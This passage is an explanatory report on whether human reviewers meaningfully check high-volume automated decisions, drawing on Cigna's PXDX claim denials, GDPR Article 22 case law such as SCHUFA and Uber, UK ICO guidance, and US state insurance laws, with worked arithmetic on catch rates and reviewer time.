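# Human Review of High-Volume Automated Decisions

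## What a human check on automated decisions has to do

Insurers, employers, lenders and public bodies use software to decide more individual cases than any staff could work through by hand. The software may determine whether an insurer pays a medical bill, or which benefit claims a welfare office treats as fraud. An automated decision is one that software makes, or comes so close to making that the human step rarely changes the outcome. In human review, a person examines these decisions and can change them. Many laws rely on that person to catch the software's mistakes, above all in adverse decisions, which are those that harm the person concerned, such as a denial or a dismissal.

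Some of this software uses machine learning, and some of it is little more than a list of conditions. The difference often matters less to a reviewer than the whole decision rule, meaning the model, data, thresholds, routing and instructions that together turn a case into an outcome. Health insurance is one field that uses such rules. In a 2024 survey of large American health insurers, 37% reported using AI for prior authorization (approval before treatment) and 44% for deciding claims, according to *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026). These figures don't include older forms of automation, which are also in use.

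### One claim, from submission to appeal

In the fall of 2021, Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. The claim went to Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reconstructed how Cigna handled it from internal company records and interviews with former staff.

Cigna kept a list, called PXDX for "procedure-to-diagnosis", of the tests and treatments it accepted for particular illnesses. Software compared the test and diagnosis on a claim with this list and marked the claim for denial if they didn't match. Many other systems instead compute a score, such as how likely a claim is to be improper, and their operators set the threshold at which the outcome switches from approval to denial.

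The system could then pay matching claims automatically, while proposed denials went to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna. Former employees said these doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patient's file. Cigna said this was incorrect and that it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings.

Van Terheyden then received a letter notifying him that the test was not "medically necessary". He appealed, and a different Cigna doctor upheld the denial. He then went to external review, a second appeal to someone independent of the insurer. The Affordable Care Act opened external review to everyone with private coverage, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

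Three doctors had a chance to correct this denial, and the third did. In the ordinary process, a nurse would also have screened the claim before the medical director saw it. Former executives said processing a denial that way cost up to a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had previously found it cheaper to pay small claims.

People had also made decisions much earlier, when they wrote the list. In 2014 Cigna officials considered adding a test of the autonomic nervous system. They estimated in a presentation that the change would lead Cigna to deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million. They added the test, which settled thousands of claims before anyone had submitted them. A doctor signing off on a single denial could not reopen that decision.

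### When a person looks, and at what

A company that tells a regulator "a human reviews our decisions" could be describing several quite different arrangements.

The most demanding form of check is review of every case before the outcome takes effect. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how European Union institutions handle personal data, considers oversight at this stage potentially the most consequential because a reviewer can still prevent the harm (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). American states that require such review of health insurers tend to require it only for denials. Arizona's HB 2175 requires a health care provider to review a claim independently before the insurer denies it, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Iowa's HF 2635 lets an algorithm do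 the initial review of a prior authorization request but forbids insurers to make it the sole basis for a denial, as Becker's reports in *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026*. Insurers can then issue approvals without human review. Mello and colleagues favour this for clear cases because it frees reviewers for harder ones, though it leaves wrongly approved claims for some other control to catch.

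Review on request begins only when somebody objects. A Cigna corporate document estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial. The inspector general of the US health department, HHS OIG, studied Medicare Advantage, the private plans within the public programme that mainly covers people over 65. When those insurers reversed a wrongful denial, it was often because the patient or the provider had disputed it, though some insurers found their own errors. Review on request therefore helps people who understand the notice and have months to spare, while a wrong denial that nobody contests usually stays in place.

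In sampling, reviewers examine only a sample of finished cases. The inspector general's study, as Policy & Medicine describes it, used a stratified random sample of 250 prior authorization denials and 250 payment denials issued by 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts read every file, and physicians read the medical records in a subset. HHS OIG (2022) concluded that 18% of the denied payment requests had met the rules. For a simple random sample of 250, the margin of error on that figure would be about five percentage points either way (a stratified sample's differs somewhat). Sampling works well for estimating how often a process goes wrong, but it does little to help the people wronged. As the EDPS points out, the harm may already have happened, and people outside the sample get no correction.

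Finally, someone can supervise the system as a whole by watching the totals, testing the decision rule and halting the system. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes "stop-the-line" authority, which lets operators pause an entire system when they suspect a systemic fault, without risk of reprisal. Some faults are visible only at this level. A mismatch between test and diagnosis looks like a sensible reason to refuse a single claim, and only someone looking at thousands of claims can see that the list itself is wrong.

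### What counts as an improvement

The EDPS defines meaningful oversight as "active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions taken by the system", as opposed to a formality or a symbolic gesture. The word "improves" is useful because it means that whether a check meets the definition can be assessed by counting. The EDPS offers this as a working definition, not an interpretation of the law. Legal tests of human involvement are separate, although the EU guidelines quoted in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), also exclude fabricated involvement.

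Suppose a system proposes 1,000 denials, 100 of which are wrong, and two teams of reviewers each check all 1,000. The base rate of error, the share of the system's decisions that are wrong before anyone reviews them, is 10%.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials corrected, out of 100 | 60 | 20 |
| Correct denials wrongly reversed, out of 900 | 27 | 67 |
| All denials reversed, out of 1,000 | 87 | 87 |
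| Wrong decisions left after review | 67 | 147 |

Team A's catch rate, the share of wrong decisions that reviewers correct, is 60%, and Team B's is 20%. Both teams have an override rate of 8.7%, which is the share of all reviewed decisions that they reverse, rightly or wrongly. Team A cuts the number of wrong decisions by a third. Team B makes so many false overrides, which are reversals of correct denials, that the insurer ends up with more mistakes than the software made alone. An auditor who saw only the override rate could not tell the two teams apart.

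The general condition is short. Write *b* for the base rate of error, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the share of correct decisions that reviewers wrongly reverse. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*b* × *c* > (1 − *b*) × *f*.

If 10% of the software's decisions are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those errors, they correct more errors than they introduce as long as they reverse fewer than 6.7% of the correct decisions. That limit falls as the software improves. If only 1% of its decisions are wrong and reviewers still catch 60% of the errors, the limit is 0.6%.

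The arithmetic counts a wrongly refused treatment and a wrongly paid bill as equally bad. Few claimants would accept that, so a regulator may want to weight them differently. Somebody also has to establish which decisions were wrong, independently of both the software and the reviewers. That is expensive, and cases that depend on discretion may have no agreed answer.

### Four conditions

A reviewer can correct a wrong decision only if several conditions are met. The reviewer has to look at the case, recognise the error, and be able to establish and change the outcome. What the reviewer has learned about the system must also still be true.

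Reviewers need enough time to open a file and look for mistakes. The average PXDX denial took 1.2 seconds, according to documents that ProPublica obtained. But having time doesn't ensure that a reviewer will find a mistake. Judging by his letter, the second Cigna doctor did consult van Terheyden's records. He upheld the denial because they showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, even though documenting a deficiency requires a test.

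Reviewers also need to be able to spot errors. A reviewer who reversed one denial in ten at random would correct 10 of the 100 wrong denials above but also reverse 90 of the 900 correct ones. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other available evidence, limits how much professional skill helps. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. Expertise also doesn't help if the experts are excluded or lack authority. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The Royal Statistical Society had offered to help examine the method but was met with non-disclosure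 agreements, and Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied it.

A reviewer needs access to the facts of the case and the decision rule that produced the outcome, as well as the authority to reverse it. Someone who sees only the outcome can do little except agree with it. A partial view can be nearly as bad. Mello and colleagues worry that when an AI tool assembles the evidence and writes the summary, the doctor starts with a preconceived idea of the right answer. Reviewers must also be able to use their authority to reverse a decision in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a profiling algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the formal right to change a classification, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited it.

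Reviewers with access and authority may still fail to check decisions properly. Under Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme from 2016 to 2019, staff were formally responsible for validating debt notices and, according to the EDPS, had the power and understanding to override them. But management set targets for the number of notices, and many staff processed notices without proper review.

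The last condition is that the decision rule stays the same, or that reviewers know when and how it has changed. The EDPS checklist calls for a review of the oversight procedure whenever the system is updated, because a change in its logic can make earlier training obsolete. Suppose that after an update the next 1,000 denials include 150 wrong ones, and that 50 of these are of a kind Team A has never met and does not recognise. The team works exactly as before and corrects 60. Its catch rate has dropped from 60% to 40%, but its override rate has only moved from 8.7% to about 8.6%, so the usual dashboard would show nothing odd. A stable rule is not enough by itself, since a bad list can go uncorrected for a decade.

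These conditions overlap with a set that the EDPS takes from Sterz and colleagues' *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024): means to intervene, access to information, agency, and "fitting intentions". The last has no counterpart among the four conditions above, which is a good reason not to treat them as jointly sufficient. A reviewer can have everything needed to catch an error and still prefer to leave it alone. In experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending showed no tendency to follow fair recommendations over unfair ones, and employees tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

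### Compared with what

It would be unfair to judge automated decisions against a standard of careful human judgment that insurers never met. Most of the wrongful payment denials in the HHS OIG sample came from human error in manual claims review, such as overlooking a document, or from systems that the insurer had not programmed or updated correctly. The 18% figure also covers denials already issued, so it measures the errors left after whatever checks the insurers had, not how often software errs on its own.

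Hurried review also predates AI. Jude Odu once worked in UnitedHealthcare's appeals and denials department, though not on the committee that made the decisions. He recalled in WLRN's *The 'unintended consequences' of using AI in health insurance coverage decisions* that nurses and a medical director would discuss a case for "maybe 30 seconds" before denying it. This is one person's recollection of one department, but it is broadly consistent with the inspector general's findings.

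A fair test therefore needs three error counts on comparable cases: the software alone, the software with its reviewers, and people working without the software at a staffing level the organisation would really pay for. The EDPS definition compares only the software with and without its reviewers. That comparison is right for judging the reviewers, but a public body cannot use it to decide whether to automate. The totals also don't show how the errors are distributed. Tired clerks make different sorts of mistakes, whereas one wrong entry in a list like Cigna's leads to the refusal of every claimant with the same test and diagnosis until somebody changes the list.

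## Establishing who takes the decision

Comparing the software with and without its reviewers assumes that the reviewers took part in the decision, which is often the first thing in dispute. The company points to an employee's name on the file, and the claimant replies that the software had already made the decision. In the European Union, whether the decision was lawful may depend on whether a reviewer took part.

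A signature at the end of the process doesn't show whether the signer decided anything. To find out, an auditor can take one case and check who saw it before the outcome took effect, what they saw, whether they could change the outcome, and whether people in that job ever change one.

### Working through a case

Starting with a list of all outcomes is best, because a list of reviewed cases leaves out people whose cases nobody looked at. Each adverse decision should have a recorded human action from before the letter or rejection email was sent or the account was closed. Later review can still help, but by then the person has received the software's decision.

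The auditor needs to see the reviewer's screen as it looked when the decision was made, including the score or recommendation. System logs may also show whether the reviewer opened the underlying file. A doctor who signs a batch of denials from a list, as former Cigna employees described, has seen the software's conclusions but not the evidence for them.

Job descriptions and software permissions show whether a reviewer has the formal power to change an outcome. Advisers in the Polish job centres would have passed that check. Whether a reviewer can use the power in practice also depends on how many more steps it takes to reverse a decision than to agree with it, whether a manager has to countersign the reversal, and whether it counts against somebody's target.

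The last check is whether reviewers have changed any outcomes and, if so, in which cases and for what recorded reasons. A low override rate is weak evidence by itself, but a company that can't produce one example of a changed outcome from thousands of cases will struggle to show that its reviewers influence decisions.

### What "solely" means in Article 22

The main European rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reads this as a prohibition, so a company can breach it even if nobody objects. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company relying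 on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

A company cannot escape the article by having somebody click a button, even if a literal reading of "solely" would allow it, according to guidelines the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017. They expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. The article still applies if the reviewer approves whatever the software proposes (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), went further in a consultation draft of March 2025, arguing that assessors must have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and must also use it when the case warrants, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros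 over automated driver blocking* (2026).

### When the score is the decision

Companies can also divide the work, so that one calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies lenders with scores that predict whether a consumer will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman called OQ in the court papers, and she then asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its contractual partners made the actual decisions.

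*OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling, held that producing a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that the GDPR uses "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. As for the score's effect, the German court that referred the case had found that banks refused almost all consumers who applied with an insufficient score.

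The judges also worried that if the score were only a preparatory step, OQ might get no explanation of the logic behind it. SCHUFA would not have to explain it, because it had made no decision. The lender would have to but generally couldn't, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the score.

An auditor can test whether a lender refuses low-scoring applicants in "almost all cases" by calculating the share of applicants below the threshold that it accepted anyway. A lender that accepts 2% of them looks much like the banks in the German court's findings, while one that accepts 30% does not. The CJEU gave no percentage, so the status of lenders between those rates is unsettled. The auditor also can't tell from this share whether a lender simply follows the score or examines each application and independently agrees with it, so the auditor still has to look at the screens and the files.

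### The reviewers in Krakow

Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and some of those drivers went to court in Amsterdam to get the data behind the decisions. Uber argued that one or more members of its risk team in Krakow had manually investigated each driver after its software flagged possible fraud.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected this argument on 4 April 2023. WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023) reports the court's finding that Uber had not shown the team's work to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". Nobody had spoken to the drivers, and the court could not point to any examples or figures showing that the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make it permanent. WageIndicator's summary ends by saying that all cases involved meaningful human intervention, but this contradicts its own account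 of the reasoning and is probably a mistake. Fountain Court Chambers (2023) and Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) both report that the court rejected Uber's reliance on humans in the loop, and Fountain Court Chambers adds that the court overturned the first-instance judgment on this point.

The court decided two linked cases on the same day. One concerned how Uber matched drivers to passengers, set fares and calculated ratings. The other concerned Ola, a rival platform, and included a request for Ola's "fraud probability score". The court largely granted the drivers' requests for information, according to the Dutch case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023). In October 2023, the court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply, Eurofound reports.

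The court's method is useful to auditors. Staff who really investigate leave evidence of it, such as a note of a phone call or a driver's restored account. The judges looked for such evidence and found none.

In August 2026 the AP fined Uber €824,990,000 after finding that the company's systems had automatically deactivated drivers between 2018 and 2022 on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings. The French regulator, CNIL, cooperated on the case, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber denies ever having automated permanent deactivations and says that low ratings led to only 126 deactivations across Europe in 2021, according to Newsbeast's *Ολλανδία*. It has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

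### The British version

Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have applied in place of Article 22, which the UK inherited from the EU. Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. Article 22D lets a minister specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, that human involvement in certain kinds of case does or does not count as meaningful, so a future government could declare minimal review sufficient.

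The EU and UK rules differ more in their consequences than in how they define a solely automated decision. The EU rule makes such a decision unlawful unless an exception applies. The UK now generally allows it, provided that the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter conditions remain for health data and other sensitive categories. The *Data Protection Act 2018* sets parallel rules for police and other law enforcement bodies, which can omit these safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation. If they do, they must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

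The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, set out what it expects of the human reviewer in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft on automated decision-making (ADM) dated 31 March 2026. The reviewer should be trained to understand the system's logic and limits, take into account the data behind the decision, and have the discretion and authority to change the decision. The reviewer has to be involved in every decision before the organisation applies it to the person. Spot checks don't count, because no human is involved in the decisions that go unchecked.

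In the ICO's example of an adequate arrangement, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has often been late, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides whether to issue a warning. Nothing in the example suggests that the manager must reinvestigate each late arrival.

The draft is harder to apply to a list like Cigna's. The ICO does not count software as making a decision when it merely applies a simple rule that a person has set, such as which payment cards a business accepts. But it also says that designing a system is not meaningful involvement, because that happens long before anyone faces a real case. If a British insurer used such a list, the first principle would imply that people decided every claim when they wrote it, while the second would imply that nobody decided any of them. Judging whether a patient needed a test probably evaluates that patient in a way that accepting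 a card does not, though the draft leaves room to argue.

The ICO's consultation closed on 29 May. Final guidance was due that summer, and a statutory code of practice is unlikely to take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. No final guidance seems to have appeared by early October 2026, so organisations can't yet treat the draft criteria as settled.

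### Rules that demand a person

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets design requirements for high-risk systems, which include many tools for recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. These requirements now start in December 2027. Providers must build each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

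Article 14 covers what overseers must be able to do, but it does not generally require anyone to look at a particular case. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. A lender could therefore comply with Article 14 and still breach Article 22 of the GDPR if it gives staff an effective way to override decisions but no time to use it.

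Under American health insurance laws, whether a human must take the decision depends on the outcome. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may make that determination, and they must review the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the individual circumstances. Arizona's HB 2175 requires the reviewer to exercise independent medical judgment and not to rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

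California's rule is the easiest of these to audit because it specifies what the reviewer must consider. If the log shows that the doctor never opened the file, the doctor can't have considered the patient's history. But the rule covers only denials based on medical necessity, not those made on other grounds, such as a missing form.

In September 2026 California also passed a law on dismissals that rest on AI alone. Such a rule raises the same difficulty as in Europe, because someone has to decide how much human work is enough for a decision no longer to rest on AI alone. California's privacy regulator has decided this for its own rules on automated decision-making technology, whose duties apply from 1 January 2027. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

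| Rule | When it applies | What the person must do | If no such person takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Significant decisions about people | Consider the relevant data, with authority and competence to change the outcome (regulators' guidelines) | Unlawful unless contract, law or explicit consent permits it |
| UK GDPR Articles 22A–22D | Significant decisions about people | Take a meaningful part, in every case and before the outcome applies (ICO draft) | Generally lawful with safeguards; stricter for sensitive data |
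| EU AI Act Article 14 | High-risk systems | Be able to understand, override and stop the system | Breach of the Act, whatever the outcomes |
| California SB 1120 | Determinations of medical necessity | Review the provider's recommendation, clinical history and circumstances | The insurer may not deny, delay or modify care |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Health insurance denials | Exercise independent medical judgment | The insurer may not deny |

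### The applicants nobody looked at

To examine how its test works in recruitment, the ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, as reported in Tech Times' *ICO Tells UK Employers* (2026). Most employers thought their tools only supported decisions. Their hiring managers looked at scores on a dashboard and chose by hand who went through to the next stage.

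The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent signs that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. Managers either confirmed the low score or did nothing. In one case study, a tool marked each candidate red, amber or green. The manager had been trained to review everyone, but concentrated on the greens, looked at some of the ambers and only glanced at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO concluded that the software alone had decided to reject the red candidates, even though a person had clicked the button.

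The same tool and manager can produce human decisions for some applicants and automated decisions for others. Suppose 1,000 people apply, and the tool marks 100 applications green, 200 amber and 700 red. If the manager properly reads every green application and half the amber ones, a person has decided 200 cases and the software has decided the other 800. An auditor who sampled only the applicants invited to interview would find a careful human decision in every case.

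The ICO does not say how many employers or applicants this affected, and 30-odd employers are not a random sample of the British labour market. The findings show that the pattern exists among employers who believed they were complying, but not how common it is. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British HR and talent professionals reported automating rejections entirely. That figure would be remarkable if accurate, but Zinc sells to the people it surveyed.

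According to Tech Times, the ICO has written to 16 organisations that it thought were probably not complying with the rules, and they have promised to act on its recommendations. The ICO says employers can either have someone properly consider every candidate, or accept that the decisions are automated and apply the safeguards. Having someone consider every candidate would use up much of the time that the tool was supposed to save.

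### Routing as a hidden decision

In recruitment, the software sends the candidates it rates highest to a human, and the others drop out without human review. Health insurers tend to do the reverse. Their software approves straightforward requests by itself and sends the rest to a clinician, so a patient risks refusal only if the request goes to a clinician.

Insurers rely on this arrangement when they say that AI never denies care. UnitedHealth Group's chief financial officer, Wayne DeVeydt, told reporters in July 2026 that AI does not determine whether his company approves or denies care, and Cigna and Aetna have made similar statements, according to TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*. Stacie Sutter of Ensemble Health Partners, a company that handles billing for hospitals and doctors, accepts that this is technically true. But she objects that the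 technology "determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway" and affects the condition in which those cases reach a clinician. Ensemble's clients are the providers in these disputes with insurers, and the article gives no denial figures to test her account.

Her point about the pathway is arithmetically sound, though. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests, its software approves 800, and clinicians deny 30% of the other 200, or 60 requests. The insurer then tightens the threshold so that the software routes another 200 requests to the clinicians. These cases are less doubtful, and the clinicians deny only 15% of them, but total denials still rise from 60 to 90. The clinicians have applied the same medical standards throughout and the software still hasn't denied anything, but 30 patients have lost a treatment that the software would previously have approved.

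Routing can determine the outcome of a request as well as shift its odds. If the software assembles the file and leaves out a relevant test result, the clinician may have no reason to suspect that it exists. If clinicians refuse nearly everything that arrives with a certain flag, the flag is effectively the decision, much as the score was for the German banks. SCHUFA isn't legal authority for American insurers, but its method of checking what happened to the cases the software picked out also applies to them. Sutter wants insurers to publish approval, denial and overturn rates separately for routed and unrouted requests, which would provide much of that information.

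The insurers' reply is still partly persuasive. If clinicians read the files they receive and approve most of the requests, the software has only determined which requests they review, and any organisation with limited staff has to make that selection somehow. The state laws also require insurers to send every possible denial to a clinician. But California's ban on software that "delays" care might apply, because a request sent to a clinician's queue takes longer than one approved immediately. A patient could argue that the tool caused this delay on grounds of medical necessity, though it is unclear whether a court would interpret "delays" that broadly.

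### Whether a nominal human pays

A rule that applies only when no human takes part gives companies a reason to add a token reviewer. Under Article 22, the prohibition does not cover a decision that a person meaningfully reviews. If a signature can pass for meaningful review, a company can avoid the prohibition by having someone spend a second or two on each decision.

Regulators and courts reply that they look at substance, and they are right about the law. A token reviewer does not count under the 2017 guidelines, the Amsterdam judgment, the AP's draft or the ICO's findings. The burden of proof also helps, because an organisation that processes personal data must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the GDPR's principles, as the CJEU noted in the SCHUFA ruling. Uber lost largely because it could not show what its team had done.

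The reply is weaker on detection. Somebody has to suspect that the reviewer is nominal, and the logs that would prove it belong to the company. The drivers in Amsterdam had to sue, and they lost on this point at first instance before winning on appeal. The case behind the AP's fine began with a complaint to the CNIL in 2020 and took about six years, even though the AP found that there was no reviewer whose work needed assessing. PPC Land reports an AP survey in which nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention, and such people are unlikely to complain that they were denied it. PPC Land also cites figures showing that the AP imposed fines in 0.03% of cases from 2018 to 2023. A company weighing the cost of real review could reasonably conclude that a nominal one would go unnoticed for years.

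The British reform reduces the temptation, since an employer can now admit that software rejects applicants and stay within the law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a similar change, which would turn Article 22 into a set of conditions for automated decisions and make clear that a company may automate a decision even if a human could have made it. The drawback is that protection then depends on people asking for human review after the decision, and most people who receive a refusal don't contest it.

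The American statutes have the same problem. Arizona law already requires a doctor, so an insurer can't avoid the law by adding one, but the insurer can still appear to comply by using a doctor who only signs. The two kinds of rule differ less than they seem to, because under both the outcome depends on whether someone can prove what the reviewer did.

That is a reason to presume a decision is automated unless the organisation can produce a record of the human work on that case. In its draft, the ICO already tells organisations to keep such a record. But a form with "reviewed, agree" already ticked can produce a complete log of reviews that nobody did. The quickest way to detect this is usually to compare the number of cases in the log with the hours the reviewers had.

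## Calculating whether reviewers have enough time

Comparing the cases with the hours takes one multiplication. Let *V* be the number of decisions that need review in a month, *L* the time a reviewer needs to review one of them properly, and *C* the reviewer time available that month. The reviewers can do the job only if

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, sets out the test in this form for patent offices, courts and scientific journals, and calls *C*/(*VL*) the coverage ratio. If 10,000 denials need five minutes each, the work takes 833 hours, so a team with 250 hours has a coverage ratio of 30%. The team can review three in ten denials properly, spend 90 seconds on every one, or do something in between.

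Naito describes the inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions, and he gives no ratio at which review stops working. An auditor can still use the arithmetic to show that a team didn't have enough time to review every case properly. Passing the test doesn't show that the team did so, because it may have spent its hours on something else.

*V* and *C* are usually easy to get, but people tend to disagree about *L*. The decision log gives *V*, and the staff rota gives *C* once the auditor subtracts leave, training, meetings and any other work the reviewers do.

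### Timing a careful review

To estimate *L*, an auditor can draw a random sample of cases from the queue and ask experienced reviewers to work through them without a quota. The auditor should first write down what a proper review includes, because otherwise the measured times will reflect whatever the reviewers usually do. Some laws list what a review must include, as California's SB 1120 does for decisions on medical necessity. A second reviewer should check some of the results, since a quick review that reaches the wrong answer doesn't show how long a proper review takes.

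The measured time must also include the work around the judgment itself. Naito divides *L* into triage (identifying the type of statement), judgment, and response, such as drafting a reasoned rejection. Responding often takes longer when the reviewer disagrees with the software. Agreeing may take one click, while reversing the decision may mean requesting a missing record and writing an explanation. A timing sample that includes only cases of agreement will therefore underestimate the time needed.

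An average can also hide the hard cases. Suppose that 90% of cases take two minutes and the other 10% take 32, so the average is five. An organisation that times a "typical" case will get two minutes and hire 40% of the reviewers it needs. Another might calculate the average correctly but set it as a target for every case, which leaves each hard case 27 minutes short. The errors are probably concentrated in the hard cases, so the auditor should time each type of case separately. The sample also has to be fairly large. With this mix, timing 100 reviews gives the average to within about 1.8 minutes, and timing 400 gives it to within about 0.9.

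### Cigna's 100 hours

Cigna's doctors reportedly denied more than 300,000 payment requests through its PXDX system over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of review. At five minutes each, reviewing the same requests would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 83 doctors working 300 hours each over the two months. In 100 hours, the doctors could have reviewed 1,200 requests at that pace, or 0.4% of the total.

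Five minutes per claim is an assumption, and nobody has published a timing study of these claims. But the conclusion hardly depends on that figure, because even at 30 seconds per claim, the doctors would have needed 2,500 hours.

One medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month, according to internal Cigna records that Rucker, Miller and Armstrong describe in a joint investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. In a 160-hour month, that leaves at most 9.6 seconds per claim, assuming the doctor did nothing else. An outsider can calculate this limit without seeing any logs. The actual time may have been far shorter. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that "it takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time", or a fifth of a second each, according to Becker's article *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

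All of these figures come from one investigation, and Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure. The lawsuit described below relies on the same investigation, so the court papers don't confirm the figures independently.

Cigna might not have hired 83 doctors even if it had been required to review every denial properly. It had previously paid many small claims because denying them by hand cost too much. For the autonomic nervous system test, it estimated 17,800 more denials a year and $2.4 million in savings, or about $135 per denial. At five minutes each, the extra reviews would have taken about 1,480 hours a year, most of one doctor's working time. Five minutes of a doctor's time costs well under $135, so Cigna would still have saved money. If a full manual review had cost $200 or $300, paying the claims would have been cheaper.

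An insurer that can't staff its reviews can therefore change its decision rule to mark fewer claims for denial, even though it can't control how many claims arrive. The patent offices Naito describes don't have this option, because anyone may submit an application. He calculates that if their workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. Before an insurer adds a test to a list or tightens a threshold, it can work out how many more reviewer hours the change will require.

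### Cigna's defence

In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PXDX is an "algorithm". It admits using the process to speed payment for common, low-cost tests and to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarises its case, Cigna says its medical directors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim". Cigna argues that relying on the policies made the directors efficient, because the policies rest on current medical evidence. It also says the directors would overturn a denial on appeal if someone sent information showing that the test was necessary.

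On this account *L* is small. Comparing a code with a policy takes seconds, and if 50 claims in a batch share the same test and diagnosis, the doctor needs to read the policy only once. But the software has already made that comparison, so a doctor who repeats it might catch a programming fault but little else. If the patient's file could change the outcome, the doctor needs time to read it. Otherwise, the doctor's signature adds almost nothing, and it would have made more sense for Cigna to have someone check the rule.

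### Checking the rule instead of each case

Reviewers can check a rule once instead of checking each case if the outcome depends only on facts that the rule uses and the records of those facts are reliable. A second bill for the same scan on the same day and a claim for treatment after the policy ended are both reasonable candidates. Establishing that the policy had ended doesn't require the patient's medical history.

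Medical necessity rarely fits this description. The plaintiffs' *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) lists what Cigna's doctors could have found by opening the files, including earlier illnesses and operations, the order of events, and complications. A diagnosis code contains little of this. Nick van Terheyden won his external review after an outside doctor read his medical record.

An insurer could test whether doctors need to read every file by picking one entry on the list, drawing 300 of its denials at random, and having doctors read those files in full. At five minutes each, this takes 25 hours. If the doctors find no wrong denials, and missed none, the insurer can be 95% confident that the entry is wrong in less than about 1% of cases. For an entry that produces 17,800 denials a year, that could still mean up to about 178 wrong denials. If the doctors find 20 wrong denials,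 the insurer needs to correct the entry or have someone read the files. The insurer would also have to repeat the test whenever it changes the entry or the clinical evidence changes.

Even a rule that passes this test may not satisfy the law, because a statute or an insurance contract may require a doctor to decide.

### The ruling in Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

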